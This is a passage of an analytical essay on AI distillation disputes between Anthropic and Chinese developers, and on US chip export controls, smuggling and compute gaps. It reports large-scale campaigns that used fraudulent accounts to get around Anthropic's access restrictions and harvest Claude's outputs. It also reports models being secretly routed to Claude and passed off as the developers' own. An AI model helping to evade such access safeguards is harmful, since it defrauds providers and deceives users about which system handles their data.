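Anthropic next accused Alibaba, in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren that eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates to 10 June. Anthropic wrote that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used about 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By those dates, the campaign began the day before the White House memorandum and continued for six weeks after it. According to Uren, Anthropic also wrote that distillation would turn "hundreds of billions of dollars" of American investment into a subsidy for the country's rivals, and asked Washington to "penalize bad behavior".

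In July, Kratsios said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest generally available model, to build Kimi K3. Deutsche Welle's Chinese service reports that he also thought Moonshot had probably trained the model in Thailand, on servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips. Treasury Secretary Bessent then threatened sanctions over covert, large-scale distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property.

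On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. Chen and Li reported that it named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai. That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much higher counts than Anthropic had in February.

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic reported in February | Exchanges Anthropic reported in September |
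|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |

The totals cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies. DeepSeek's daily rate in July was more than three times Moonshot's average. The jump from February may mean that Chinese companies were distilling far more, that Anthropic had become better at detecting it, or both.

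The September report also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. In one case, it said, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company who thought they were using Kimi exposed internal code and working passwords to an American firm. If this is true, Chinese customers have more reason to be angry than Anthropic does.

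In November, AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, revealed that US and Chinese officials had discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. This was more conciliatory than the Commerce Ministry's public statement that month, which threatened countermeasures.

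### The Chinese case

Fudan's article, published in May before the Alibaba letter and the quarrel over K3, is the fullest Chinese reply. It begins with Anthropic's admission in February that distillation is "a widely used and legitimate training method". Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley also used it to train two early open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, on the output of OpenAI's GPT models. The article asks why the same practice becomes theft when Chinese companies use it.

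It then argues that American companies also take from China. In March 2026 the American coding company Cursor released Composer 2, a model it advertised as "frontier-level at coding". Developers noticed an internal label that referred to Kimi, and a Cursor co-founder admitted the company had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A colleague later said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2.

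Anthropic's own copyright case is its biggest embarrassment in this dispute. Writers had sued the company for downloading about 7 million pirated books to train its models, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put this at around $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 works. After the February accusation, the charge of hypocrisy was at least as popular in America as in China. Elon Musk asked how anyone dared to steal what Anthropic had stolen from human programmers, and Lichtenberg found online reaction mostly sceptical.

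Finally, a Fudan University article attributes the campaign partly to worry that American companies' competitive advantage is shrinking. A leading American company may spend billions of dollars on a single training run. If a competitor can get similar abilities cheaply from the finished model, the article argues, that investment becomes a burden, and the company will ask the government to protect its position. The article also says that distillation cannot transfer a model's underlying design or its efficiency, the areas where it thinks Chinese developers have contributed most.

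Moonshot made a similar argument about K3. According to Deutsche Welle, it told the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily* that the model's improvement came from original changes to its architecture. Moonshot thus denied that distillation explains K3's performance, but its statement leaves open whether it trained on Claude's answers at all, as did the Commerce Ministry's objection to the words "relying on".

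### How common the practice is

"Distillation" covers several kinds of conduct, and the argument that everyone does it is strong for some of them and weak for others. When Anthropic called distillation legitimate, its example was a lab distilling its own model to make a smaller, cheaper one, which nobody objects to.

Distilling a competitor's model is also common, and many Chinese researchers do it openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for the AsiaOne article. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers explained how they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages. Researchers who publish such details under their own names evidently don't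 consider the practice theft. In its documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but does not tell companies to distil American models.

Stanford released Alpaca for research and prohibited commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to build competing models. This makes Alpaca a weaker precedent than it appears. The Stanford researchers had trained it on OpenAI's answers, but they recognised a limit that the Chinese companies are accused of ignoring. At least one Chinese company reportedly set a limit too. Stan (2026) reported in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, had barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. This suggests that a large developer can choose not to distil rivals' models, even if the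 practice is common.

### Whether hypocrisy answers a charge of fraud

Anthropic accuses the companies of using false identities, and in some cases stolen cards and credentials, to get into a service it refused to sell them, and of training competing models on what they got. The copyright case bears very differently on these two accusations.

The charge of hypocrisy does not answer the accusation about access, because a company that downloaded pirated books can still be defrauded through fake accounts. If anything, the comparison helps Anthropic. Fudan University itself explains that the judge in the authors' case held that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, but let the claims about pirated copies go ahead. The court was more troubled by how Anthropic had obtained the books than by what its models learned from them. By the same reasoning, the wrong in distillation would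 be the use of fraudulent accounts.

The comparison weakens Anthropic's case when it concerns how the material is used. American AI companies defend training on books and websites as learning, even when writers object, so they are in an awkward position when they call it theft for another company's model to learn from their model's answers. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that American laboratories trained on material from the internet in ways that may have broken websites' terms of service. It replies that writers can sue those laboratories in American courts, while the Chinese developers are mostly out of reach, and that the US government's interest in keeping AI from China's military does not depend on Anthropic's conduct.

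That reply is valid, but it doesn't resolve how unequal the penalties are. Anthropic paid for its piracy and continued operating, while a company on the Entity List could lose its supply of American chips, software and cloud computing. A Chinese critic can accept that fake accounts are wrong and still ask why the US should try to cripple a company for using them.

The word "fraudulent" is also partly circular, because Anthropic does not sell to anyone in China, so every Chinese customer who reaches Claude breaks its rules. Uren describes a large grey market whose buyers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, and many of them would presumably pay Anthropic directly if it let them. But this does not excuse the developers accused of distillation. Anthropic restricts the training of competing models for customers everywhere, so even a legitimate account would not have entitled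 them to do it.

### Cursor and Kimi

Cursor further trained the weights that Moonshot had published for Kimi K2.5, rather than distilling the model. Developers publish weights for this purpose. Starting from a model's weights is closer to copying than distillation is, but Moonshot had chosen to release them. Anthropic, by contrast, has never released Claude's weights, and it sells Claude's answers under terms that restrict using them to train competitors.

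Cursor's fault was not saying where the model came from. If the licence required credit, Cursor may have broken it. That would be a fair complaint against Cursor, but it would not show that American companies do what Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing. The Commerce Ministry's claim that US companies distil Chinese models would be more relevant if the ministry had named a company that broke a Chinese developer's terms.

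The Cursor case is better evidence for another of Fudan's points. Cursor, an American company, could choose which model to build on, and it would have had no reason to pick a Chinese one if Chinese models were just poor copies of American ones.

### What the law and the evidence establish

No US court has clearly decided whether training on a competitor's model infringes its intellectual property. Copyright is a poor fit because American courts require a human author, and Claude writes its own answers. Just Security calls it a novel question whether a model's outputs, collected systematically, can count as trade secrets, and Anthropic gives those outputs to any customer who asks. Just Security suggests that a charge of unauthorised access to computers might fit better, since it would rest on the false credentials, although prosecutors could hardly enforce it against people in China. As in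 the case of the books, the legal argument is therefore stronger against how the material was obtained than against its use in training.

Whether distillation itself is theft is disputed, and the Commerce Ministry has some reason to say that the American charges lack a legal basis, but the allegation about stolen cards does have one. Sanctions require much less proof than a court case. Officials can put a company on the Entity List if they have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it threatens US security or foreign policy.

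There is strong evidence that Chinese companies have trained on the output of American models. Three competing American laboratories reported it, and Chinese researchers describe doing it in their own papers. Anthropic's specific figures are less well supported. The company says it attributes each campaign with high confidence and that other firms saw the same activity in some of the February cases, but it has published only conclusions and examples, without records that outsiders could check. Grey-market resellers also make attribution harder because they serve many customers. Anthropic found that accounts it linked to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

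Kratsios's charge about K3 is the most specific and has the least public evidence behind it. When K3 came out, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than three weeks in total, because of the June order that made Anthropic disable the model. That is far too little time to train a large model from scratch, though it might be enough to improve one that was nearly finished. Anthropic's September report says the great majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded in one ten-day period went to Opus, a different line of Claude models. It says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the closely related Mythos models, and the developer it describes targeting Fable is Zhipu, which gave up and turned to models with weaker safeguards.

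The public evidence makes it likely that Moonshot trained on Claude, but it doesn't prove that Moonshot built K3 on Fable 5. The government may know more than it has published.

### How much of a model distillation can explain

An unnamed US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security admits that outsiders can't easily measure how much a given campaign improved a model.

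A rough calculation shows why the two sides can disagree about the same numbers. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion tokens, or around 2% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train its 2024 model V3. The share would be several times larger if the exchanges were long programming sessions, but still small.

Quantity is a poor guide to value, however. Most training text is ordinary writing from which a model learns language and general knowledge. The harvested answers are used at the end of training, when a model learns to reason through problems, write working software and use tools, the skills customers pay for. The Shanghai researchers' work suggests that a few thousand good examples can help at this stage. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected,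 and that the gains spread to subjects the exchanges barely mentioned. It doesn't give figures for those gains.

Distillation probably explains a good deal of why Chinese models acquire new skills so soon after American models show them, but much less of why they are cheap to run. A developer could not learn DeepSeek's memory-saving methods or K3's architecture from Claude's answers. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

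Better evidence of how much Chinese progress depends on distillation may come soon. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said that early results showed its new defences had cut the data distillers could collect by around 90 to 99%. If distillation is the main reason for Chinese progress, Chinese models should soon start to fall further behind. There is already one sign of this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and that a person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation.

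Zhipu released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If so, Zhipu could still make progress through engineering when Claude's answers became harder to get. New US limits on overseas computing took effect on 19 November, so any later delays will have at least two possible causes.

Fudan University weakens the moat argument by saying both that distillation threatens American companies, because it gives rivals similar abilities at very low cost, and that it contributes little to the best Chinese models. If distillation contributes little, Anthropic has less to fear from it. Both claims could be true if distillation mainly transfers profitable skills learned late in training, such as coding, or if American companies overestimate the threat. Either way, Anthropic has been open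 about its commercial interest. It complained to the senators about lost investment, as any company would if it believed a competitor was copying its product.

### The link to chip controls

Anthropic gives two security reasons for treating distillation as more than a commercial harm. A distilled model may acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, and Chinese developers can pass those abilities to the military and the intelligence services. There is some evidence for the second reason. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), based on a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This shows that such output is useful to the military, but not that Moonshot or Alibaba supplied it.

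In the February post, Anthropic also argued that the distillation accusations strengthened the case for chip export controls. Many people had taken the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories as proof that the controls were failing. Anthropic answered that this progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, so it did not show that clever engineering could replace computing power. It added that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, so a country with fewer chips could do less distillation as well as less training of its own.

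Chinese critics thought Anthropic revealed its motive when it used the occasion to defend export controls, a policy it had been promoting for more than a year. They would have expected a company that caught its customers breaking the rules to close their accounts, improve its defences and perhaps sue. Fudan University cites the passage on export controls when it says Anthropic raised a dispute between companies to the level of national security. Zhou Tian Finance argued in June that the "China threat" won the company favour in Washington.

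The suspicion is reasonable because the argument treats opposite results as support for chip controls. If Chinese models lag, the controls are taken to be working, and if they catch up, their developers are assumed to have copied and the controls should be tighter. The argument therefore needs another test, such as an independent estimate of how much distillation contributed to a particular model. Anthropic offered no such estimate in February. Still, a company that sincerely believed in chip controls would naturally want to explain away the best evidence against them, so the passage cannot show which motive came first.

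The claim that distillation needs chips is only partly right. The American company's computers produce the teacher model's answers, but the Chinese developer needs chips to train the student model on them. It needs many more if it uses Claude to set exercises and then has the student model practise for long periods. Still, the point of distillation is to save computing. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it appealed to teams short of computing power because they could reuse the result of one expensive query.

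Chip controls may therefore limit how much a Chinese company can do with Claude's answers, while making each answer more valuable to it. Anthropic's defences directly reduce the supply of answers, without taking chips away from Chinese companies that never distilled Claude. If the defences work as well as Anthropic says, distillation becomes a weaker reason to tighten the controls, and the case for doing so has to rest on the military danger that Amodei described before he accused anyone of copying.

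## Whether the restrictions slow Chinese AI

Many Chinese critics focused more on whether the restrictions would work than on why the Americans wanted them. They predicted that China would make its own replacements for what it could not buy and that American companies would lose customers. The evidence to late 2026 supports these predictions much better for the loss of access to Claude than for the loss of access to chips.

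### The argument that controls backfire

*DeepSeek proves ‘small yard, high fence’ cannot hinder innovation* (2025), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, is the best-known version of this argument. It appeared on 5 February, a week after Amodei's article on DeepSeek. "Small yard, high fence" is Washington's phrase for guarding a few technologies very strictly. According to the editorial, the US had withheld Nvidia's best chips since 2022 to delay Chinese AI, but DeepSeek had still made its breakthrough with little computing power, which confirmed the paradox of "sanctions driving innovation". The editorial cited the American economist Tyler Cowen, who thought the ban had forced China to find more efficient methods. The newspaper expected other countries to copy DeepSeek's approach.

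A chip shortage could plausibly make Chinese developers more efficient, because a company with plenty of chips has less reason to use them carefully. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently thinks so. The Low Down (2026) translated parts of a leaked transcript of his 2026 meeting with investors, though DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. In it he says Chinese developers may have a structural cost advantage, since American companies don't have to economise and so never learn how.

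But the editorial's broad conclusion was based on one success. DeepSeek had trained V3 on Nvidia H800s, so its models were not evidence of what a Chinese company would achieve without American chips. Cowen, as the newspaper quoted him, also conceded that the ban had delayed China's access to hardware.

The Chinese engineer whose rebuttal of Amodei circulated on WeChat accepted that the controls make the best chips harder to get and may delay some breakthroughs, according to Geopolitechs' translation. But the engineer argued that capital markets, supply chains and China's own hardware would make it impossible to seal the country off in the long run. The engineer thought AI was closer to energy, semiconductors or cloud computing, which many countries build up as infrastructure, than to nuclear weapons, "where one country can block development". The engineer also argued that published papers,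 open code and shared engineering practice had already spread the knowledge.

The engineer is right that knowledge spreads, and Amodei would mostly agree, but the comparison with nuclear weapons is less helpful than it seems. Textbooks explain much of nuclear physics too, and governments slow the spread of the weapons by controlling enriched material and the machines that produce it. Advanced chips are also hard to make, and very few companies can make them. The engineer lists semiconductors among the technologies that spread, but the ability to manufacture the best ones has spread very little.

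Fortune (2025) reported in June that Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, expected Chinese companies to get around the restrictions by stacking several weaker chips in a single package to keep up with the most advanced ones.

### What happened when Anthropic cut off Chinese customers

The argument that the restrictions are futile is strongest against Anthropic's ownership rule. *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry* (Liang and Hu, 2025), a column in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argued that forward-thinking Chinese companies would not stake their future on American AI. Liang and Hu thought Anthropic was giving up both hundreds of millions of dollars and the experience of serving customers in one of the world's largest AI markets, which helps a company improve its models.

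Their evidence that the ban would help Chinese models was thin. It was mainly comments on Reddit, including one that called the ban a "nothingburger". They also cited rankings in which Kimi K2, R1 and Qwen3 had beaten similar models from Google and Meta, but the model Chinese customers were losing was Anthropic's Claude.

Zhipu's response is better evidence. On 5 September 2025, the day after the announcement, the company told Claude's business users that they could switch to its GLM-4.5 model by changing the web address their software sent requests to, according to Telecomlive's *China’s AI startup Zhipu offers plan for Claude AI users to migrate* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* adds that Zhipu offered 20 million free tokens and a price far below Claude's. Zhipu was advertising, and an easy switch does not show that GLM-4.5 is as good as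 Claude. Still, customers could change suppliers quickly, and Anthropic's rule had given a sales opportunity to the kind of competitor it was meant to hold back.

Zhipu, by then operating as Z.ai, had another such opportunity in June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's strongest models. It began releasing GLM-5.2 the next day, and within a week the model led the rankings of openly available models (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*). The consultancy Gartner told Chinese technology chiefs to build systems that do not depend on any single model, in a note by Zhao, Chen and Yu (2026), *第一时间解读:Anthropic Claude Fable 5与Mythos 5模型暂停服务* ("First take: Anthropic suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5"). Even more American companies turned to Chinese AI, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*,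 although the article also mentions the sharply rising cost of American models, which would have had the same effect.

But OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* reports that staff at Ant and ByteDance were still using Claude in 2026. Both companies develop their own models but were willing to pay for a competitor's, which is hard to reconcile with the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang's claim that Anthropic flattered itself by thinking Chinese companies relied on it.

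Anthropic had not fully enforced the rule, so no one has yet seen what a complete cutoff would do. Chinese writers who say the rule had no effect are partly describing the results of incomplete enforcement. ByteDance would not necessarily be in trouble without Claude, since programmers often prefer the best tool but can manage with the next best.

### Smuggled chips and the charge of contradiction

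Amodei wrote in January 2025 that some of DeepSeek's chips had very likely been smuggled, and also that the export controls were working. The Chinese essayist who called him hostile to DeepSeek thought these claims contradicted each other, because the controls had apparently failed if a leading Chinese company could get banned chips.

Amodei answered that smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, such as DeepSeek's reported 50,000, but not the millions that the most powerful AI would need. He added that a million chips might be hard to move, and that if smuggling were easy, DeepSeek would probably have owned only the best chips.

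A customs service can miss some contraband and still keep most of it out, so there is no contradiction here. His claim that the controls were "actually working" is more doubtful, because in the same article he wrote that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American companies. If so, the controls had not yet done much to China's best-known developer. He was making a forecast, stated in a footnote, that the gap would grow greatly with the next generation of computing clusters.

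Amodei also overlooked a much larger breach of the controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, produced about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese intermediary. (A die is the piece of silicon at the heart of a chip.) RAND estimated their combined computing power at about 1 million H100s, far above the highest estimates of smuggling. So even if smugglers can't move a million chips unnoticed, Huawei got the equivalent through one manufacturer's carelessness. The breach came to light in 2024, before Amodei wrote.

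Huawei's use of dies made by TSMC in Taiwan also weakens Chinese claims of self-reliance. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026. Together these chips needed roughly 2.4 million dies, since each 910C contains two. Chinese factories also make dies for Huawei, and some of TSMC's will have been wasted, but TSMC supplied enough to account for most of the Ascend chips sold by then.

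Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported in October that these rentals would give China the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast came before the US restricted overseas access in November, so the second figure may now be too high. Even so, China came close to Amodei's "millions" of chips without smuggling nearly that many.

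### What Nvidia's chief executive admitted

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He and Nvidia had long denied such smuggling, and NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement of it. Liang and Hu had used Nvidia's earlier dismissal of Anthropic's smuggling claims as "tall tales" to argue that Anthropic should concentrate on innovation. Nvidia had a commercial reason to dismiss those claims, and Huang has now abandoned much of that position.

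Huang said Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said the chips were diverted further along a complicated supply chain. Many of the questions were about Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025 after getting the impression that, in Huang's words, "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". AP reports in *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and that the Justice Department is still investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

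These accounts of the hearing give no total for the chips that reached China, but they raise a question about Amodei's estimate that smugglers could move a billion dollars' worth unnoticed. AP reports that Megaspeed was buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. If investigators find that most of them went to China, a single customer will have diverted more than Amodei thought smugglers could hide.

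ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, citing a leaked record of DeepSeek's investor meeting, quotes Liang Wenfeng as saying that larger competitors need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does. His reason was that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", though he apparently did not say how many.

The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also worried about chips that never enter China. He complained that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). This was often legal in the past.

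### How much computing power China has

Despite these leaks, China has far less computing power for AI than the US. Cottier and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, studied one of China's largest data centres, a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite photographs to work out how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much electricity the computers could use. They used Huawei's sales at the time to estimate which chips would fill the buildings.

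They concluded that about 113,000 Ascend chips were running at Horinger, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, the top of which is about an eighth of Colossus 2. Of the other Chinese sites they examined closely, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

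Chip production shows a gap similar to the one between the two data centres, which cannot represent their countries on their own. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculated that Nvidia's chips would supply about 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei's, because Huawei makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. Huawei is especially short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

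In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI had asked American diplomats to coordinate global bans on Huawei's chips. For now, the shortage limits Huawei's foreign sales much as those bans would.

Amodei's forecast of a growing gap has therefore held up well. In January 2025 he put DeepSeek's reported stock of chips at between a third and half of the largest American cluster he mentioned. By late 2026, one of China's biggest sites had about a fourteenth of the leading American site's capacity. His case for the controls was always about how far ahead the US would be, and a million H100s are a much smaller share of frontier computing capacity than when he wrote.

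### What the shortage does to Chinese developers

DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has long described chips as his main difficulty. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves (暗涌), before R1 made the company famous, he said that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

In 2026, DeepSeek's founder reportedly still considered computing power China's biggest gap with the US in AI. In meeting minutes described by Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, he attributes every difference between the two countries in talent, models and applications to computing power. DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies while using about a twentieth of their computing power.

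Liang was raising money, which gave him a reason to describe a gap that money and chips could close, but he did not blame the US government for all of it. In the leaked transcript, he said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all its new funding on computing. He also said the gap was mainly in high-quality labelled data, where the limit is time rather than money or chips, so by his account DeepSeek would still be behind if the US dropped its controls tomorrow.

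The minutes also put DeepSeek's computing power at about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. This is hard to reconcile with press reports from January 2025 that it had 50,000. Either figure could be wrong, or they may count different things. If the minutes are right, DeepSeek probably had far fewer chips when it built R1 than Amodei supposed, and Global Times had a stronger argument than he acknowledged.

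DeepSeek has been moving some of its work to Huawei's chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that using them had delayed DeepSeek's training of its next model, and that DeepSeek was still answering most requests on Western hardware at the time. Huawei later allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 newer Ascend 950 chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) writes that these could probably handle DeepSeek's current traffic and much of the later stages of training. He found no proof that DeepSeek had used Huawei's chips for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of words.

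Cunningham estimates that one of Nvidia's best chips matches three to five of Huawei's at answering users, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. His estimate rises to eight to ten for training a leading model, which takes far more arithmetic and constant communication among thousands of chips.

Two cases suggest that Chinese companies can nonetheless train large models without Nvidia chips, though probably with difficulty. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Cunningham thinks this is technically feasible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days, although the model performs below the leading ones. Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips.

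Having enough chips to serve customers may be the harder problem. *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip*, by Liu and Osawa, reports that Z.ai gained users from the American restrictions, and that demand for its models and the export controls then left it increasingly short of computing power. Cutting off Claude sent customers to Z.ai, but the chip controls made it harder for Z.ai to serve them.

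### How close the models are

Despite the shortage, China's best models have stayed close to America's. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding, which means writing the parts of a web page that users see. Its release prompted Axios to publish *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

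K3 did less well on broader tests. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* places it just behind the two American models on many benchmarks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months behind overall and probably six, and expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. UK AISI and CAISI found that it performed well below the newest American models on hacking tasks. In May, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

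Most of these estimates put the gap at four to eight months, and it may be shrinking. According to The Decoder, the British institute had estimated that open models were six to ten months behind at the start of 2025 and later put the gap at four to seven months. This is the best evidence that the controls are failing, because China's leading models had drawn closer by the time K3 came out, almost four years after the US began restricting chips.

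K3 is poor evidence that a developer can do without American chips, though. If Moonshot trained it on Nvidia's GB300s in Thailand, as Michael Kratsios suspected, then the controls had a gap, as Amodei had complained. Distillation may also explain some of K3's ability.

Moonshot's engineering also helped. K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each piece of text, which greatly reduces the computing required. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips could complete a pre-training run of this size in about 49 days, compared with about five days for the same number of GB300s. The final run may account for only a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a model, because developers also test designs and data beforehand. A company short of chips can still produce a good model, but it can make fewer attempts.

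### Useless and harmful at once

Chinese officials and newspapers have called the restrictions both futile and damaging. Global Times wrote in 2025 that attempts to suppress China's technology were "doomed to failure". In July 2026 the Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate against American measures that caused "substantive harm". The China Daily editorial *AI and data governance not zero-sum game* (2026) made both claims, calling the separation of the two countries' AI industries impossible and warning of its enormous costs.

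These positions are partly compatible, because a policy can fail to stop China and still hurt Nvidia's sales. China Daily was referring largely to harm to the US and to poorer countries that would have to choose between rival technologies. But Chinese companies also complain of harm to themselves. After the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reported that export controls and Entity List designations had become the main grievance, ahead of tariffs.

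The same report describes the shortage of computing power as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Chinese laboratories still want better chips, but they have reorganised their work to do without them. One drawback is the time their engineers spend adapting models to Chinese hardware. The engineer on WeChat had predicted roughly this, with real difficulty at first and substitutes later. If this is right, both complaints can be true, although "the bans do nothing" is an exaggeration.

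Beijing seems willing to accept slower AI progress now so that Huawei has customers while it improves. When Washington allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing restricted imports, even though the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Beijing is also spending heavily to replace advanced foreign chips, which suggests that it considers them important.

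Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how soon AI becomes decisive, which is what Amodei and the engineer disagree about most. Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027 and thought a temporary American lead might become permanent, so a delay of a few years would be enough for his purposes. The engineer expected AI to spread gradually, as energy and cloud computing did. If so, a few years' delay would matter much less, and the US would have helped Huawei by keeping its strongest competitor out of the Chinese market.
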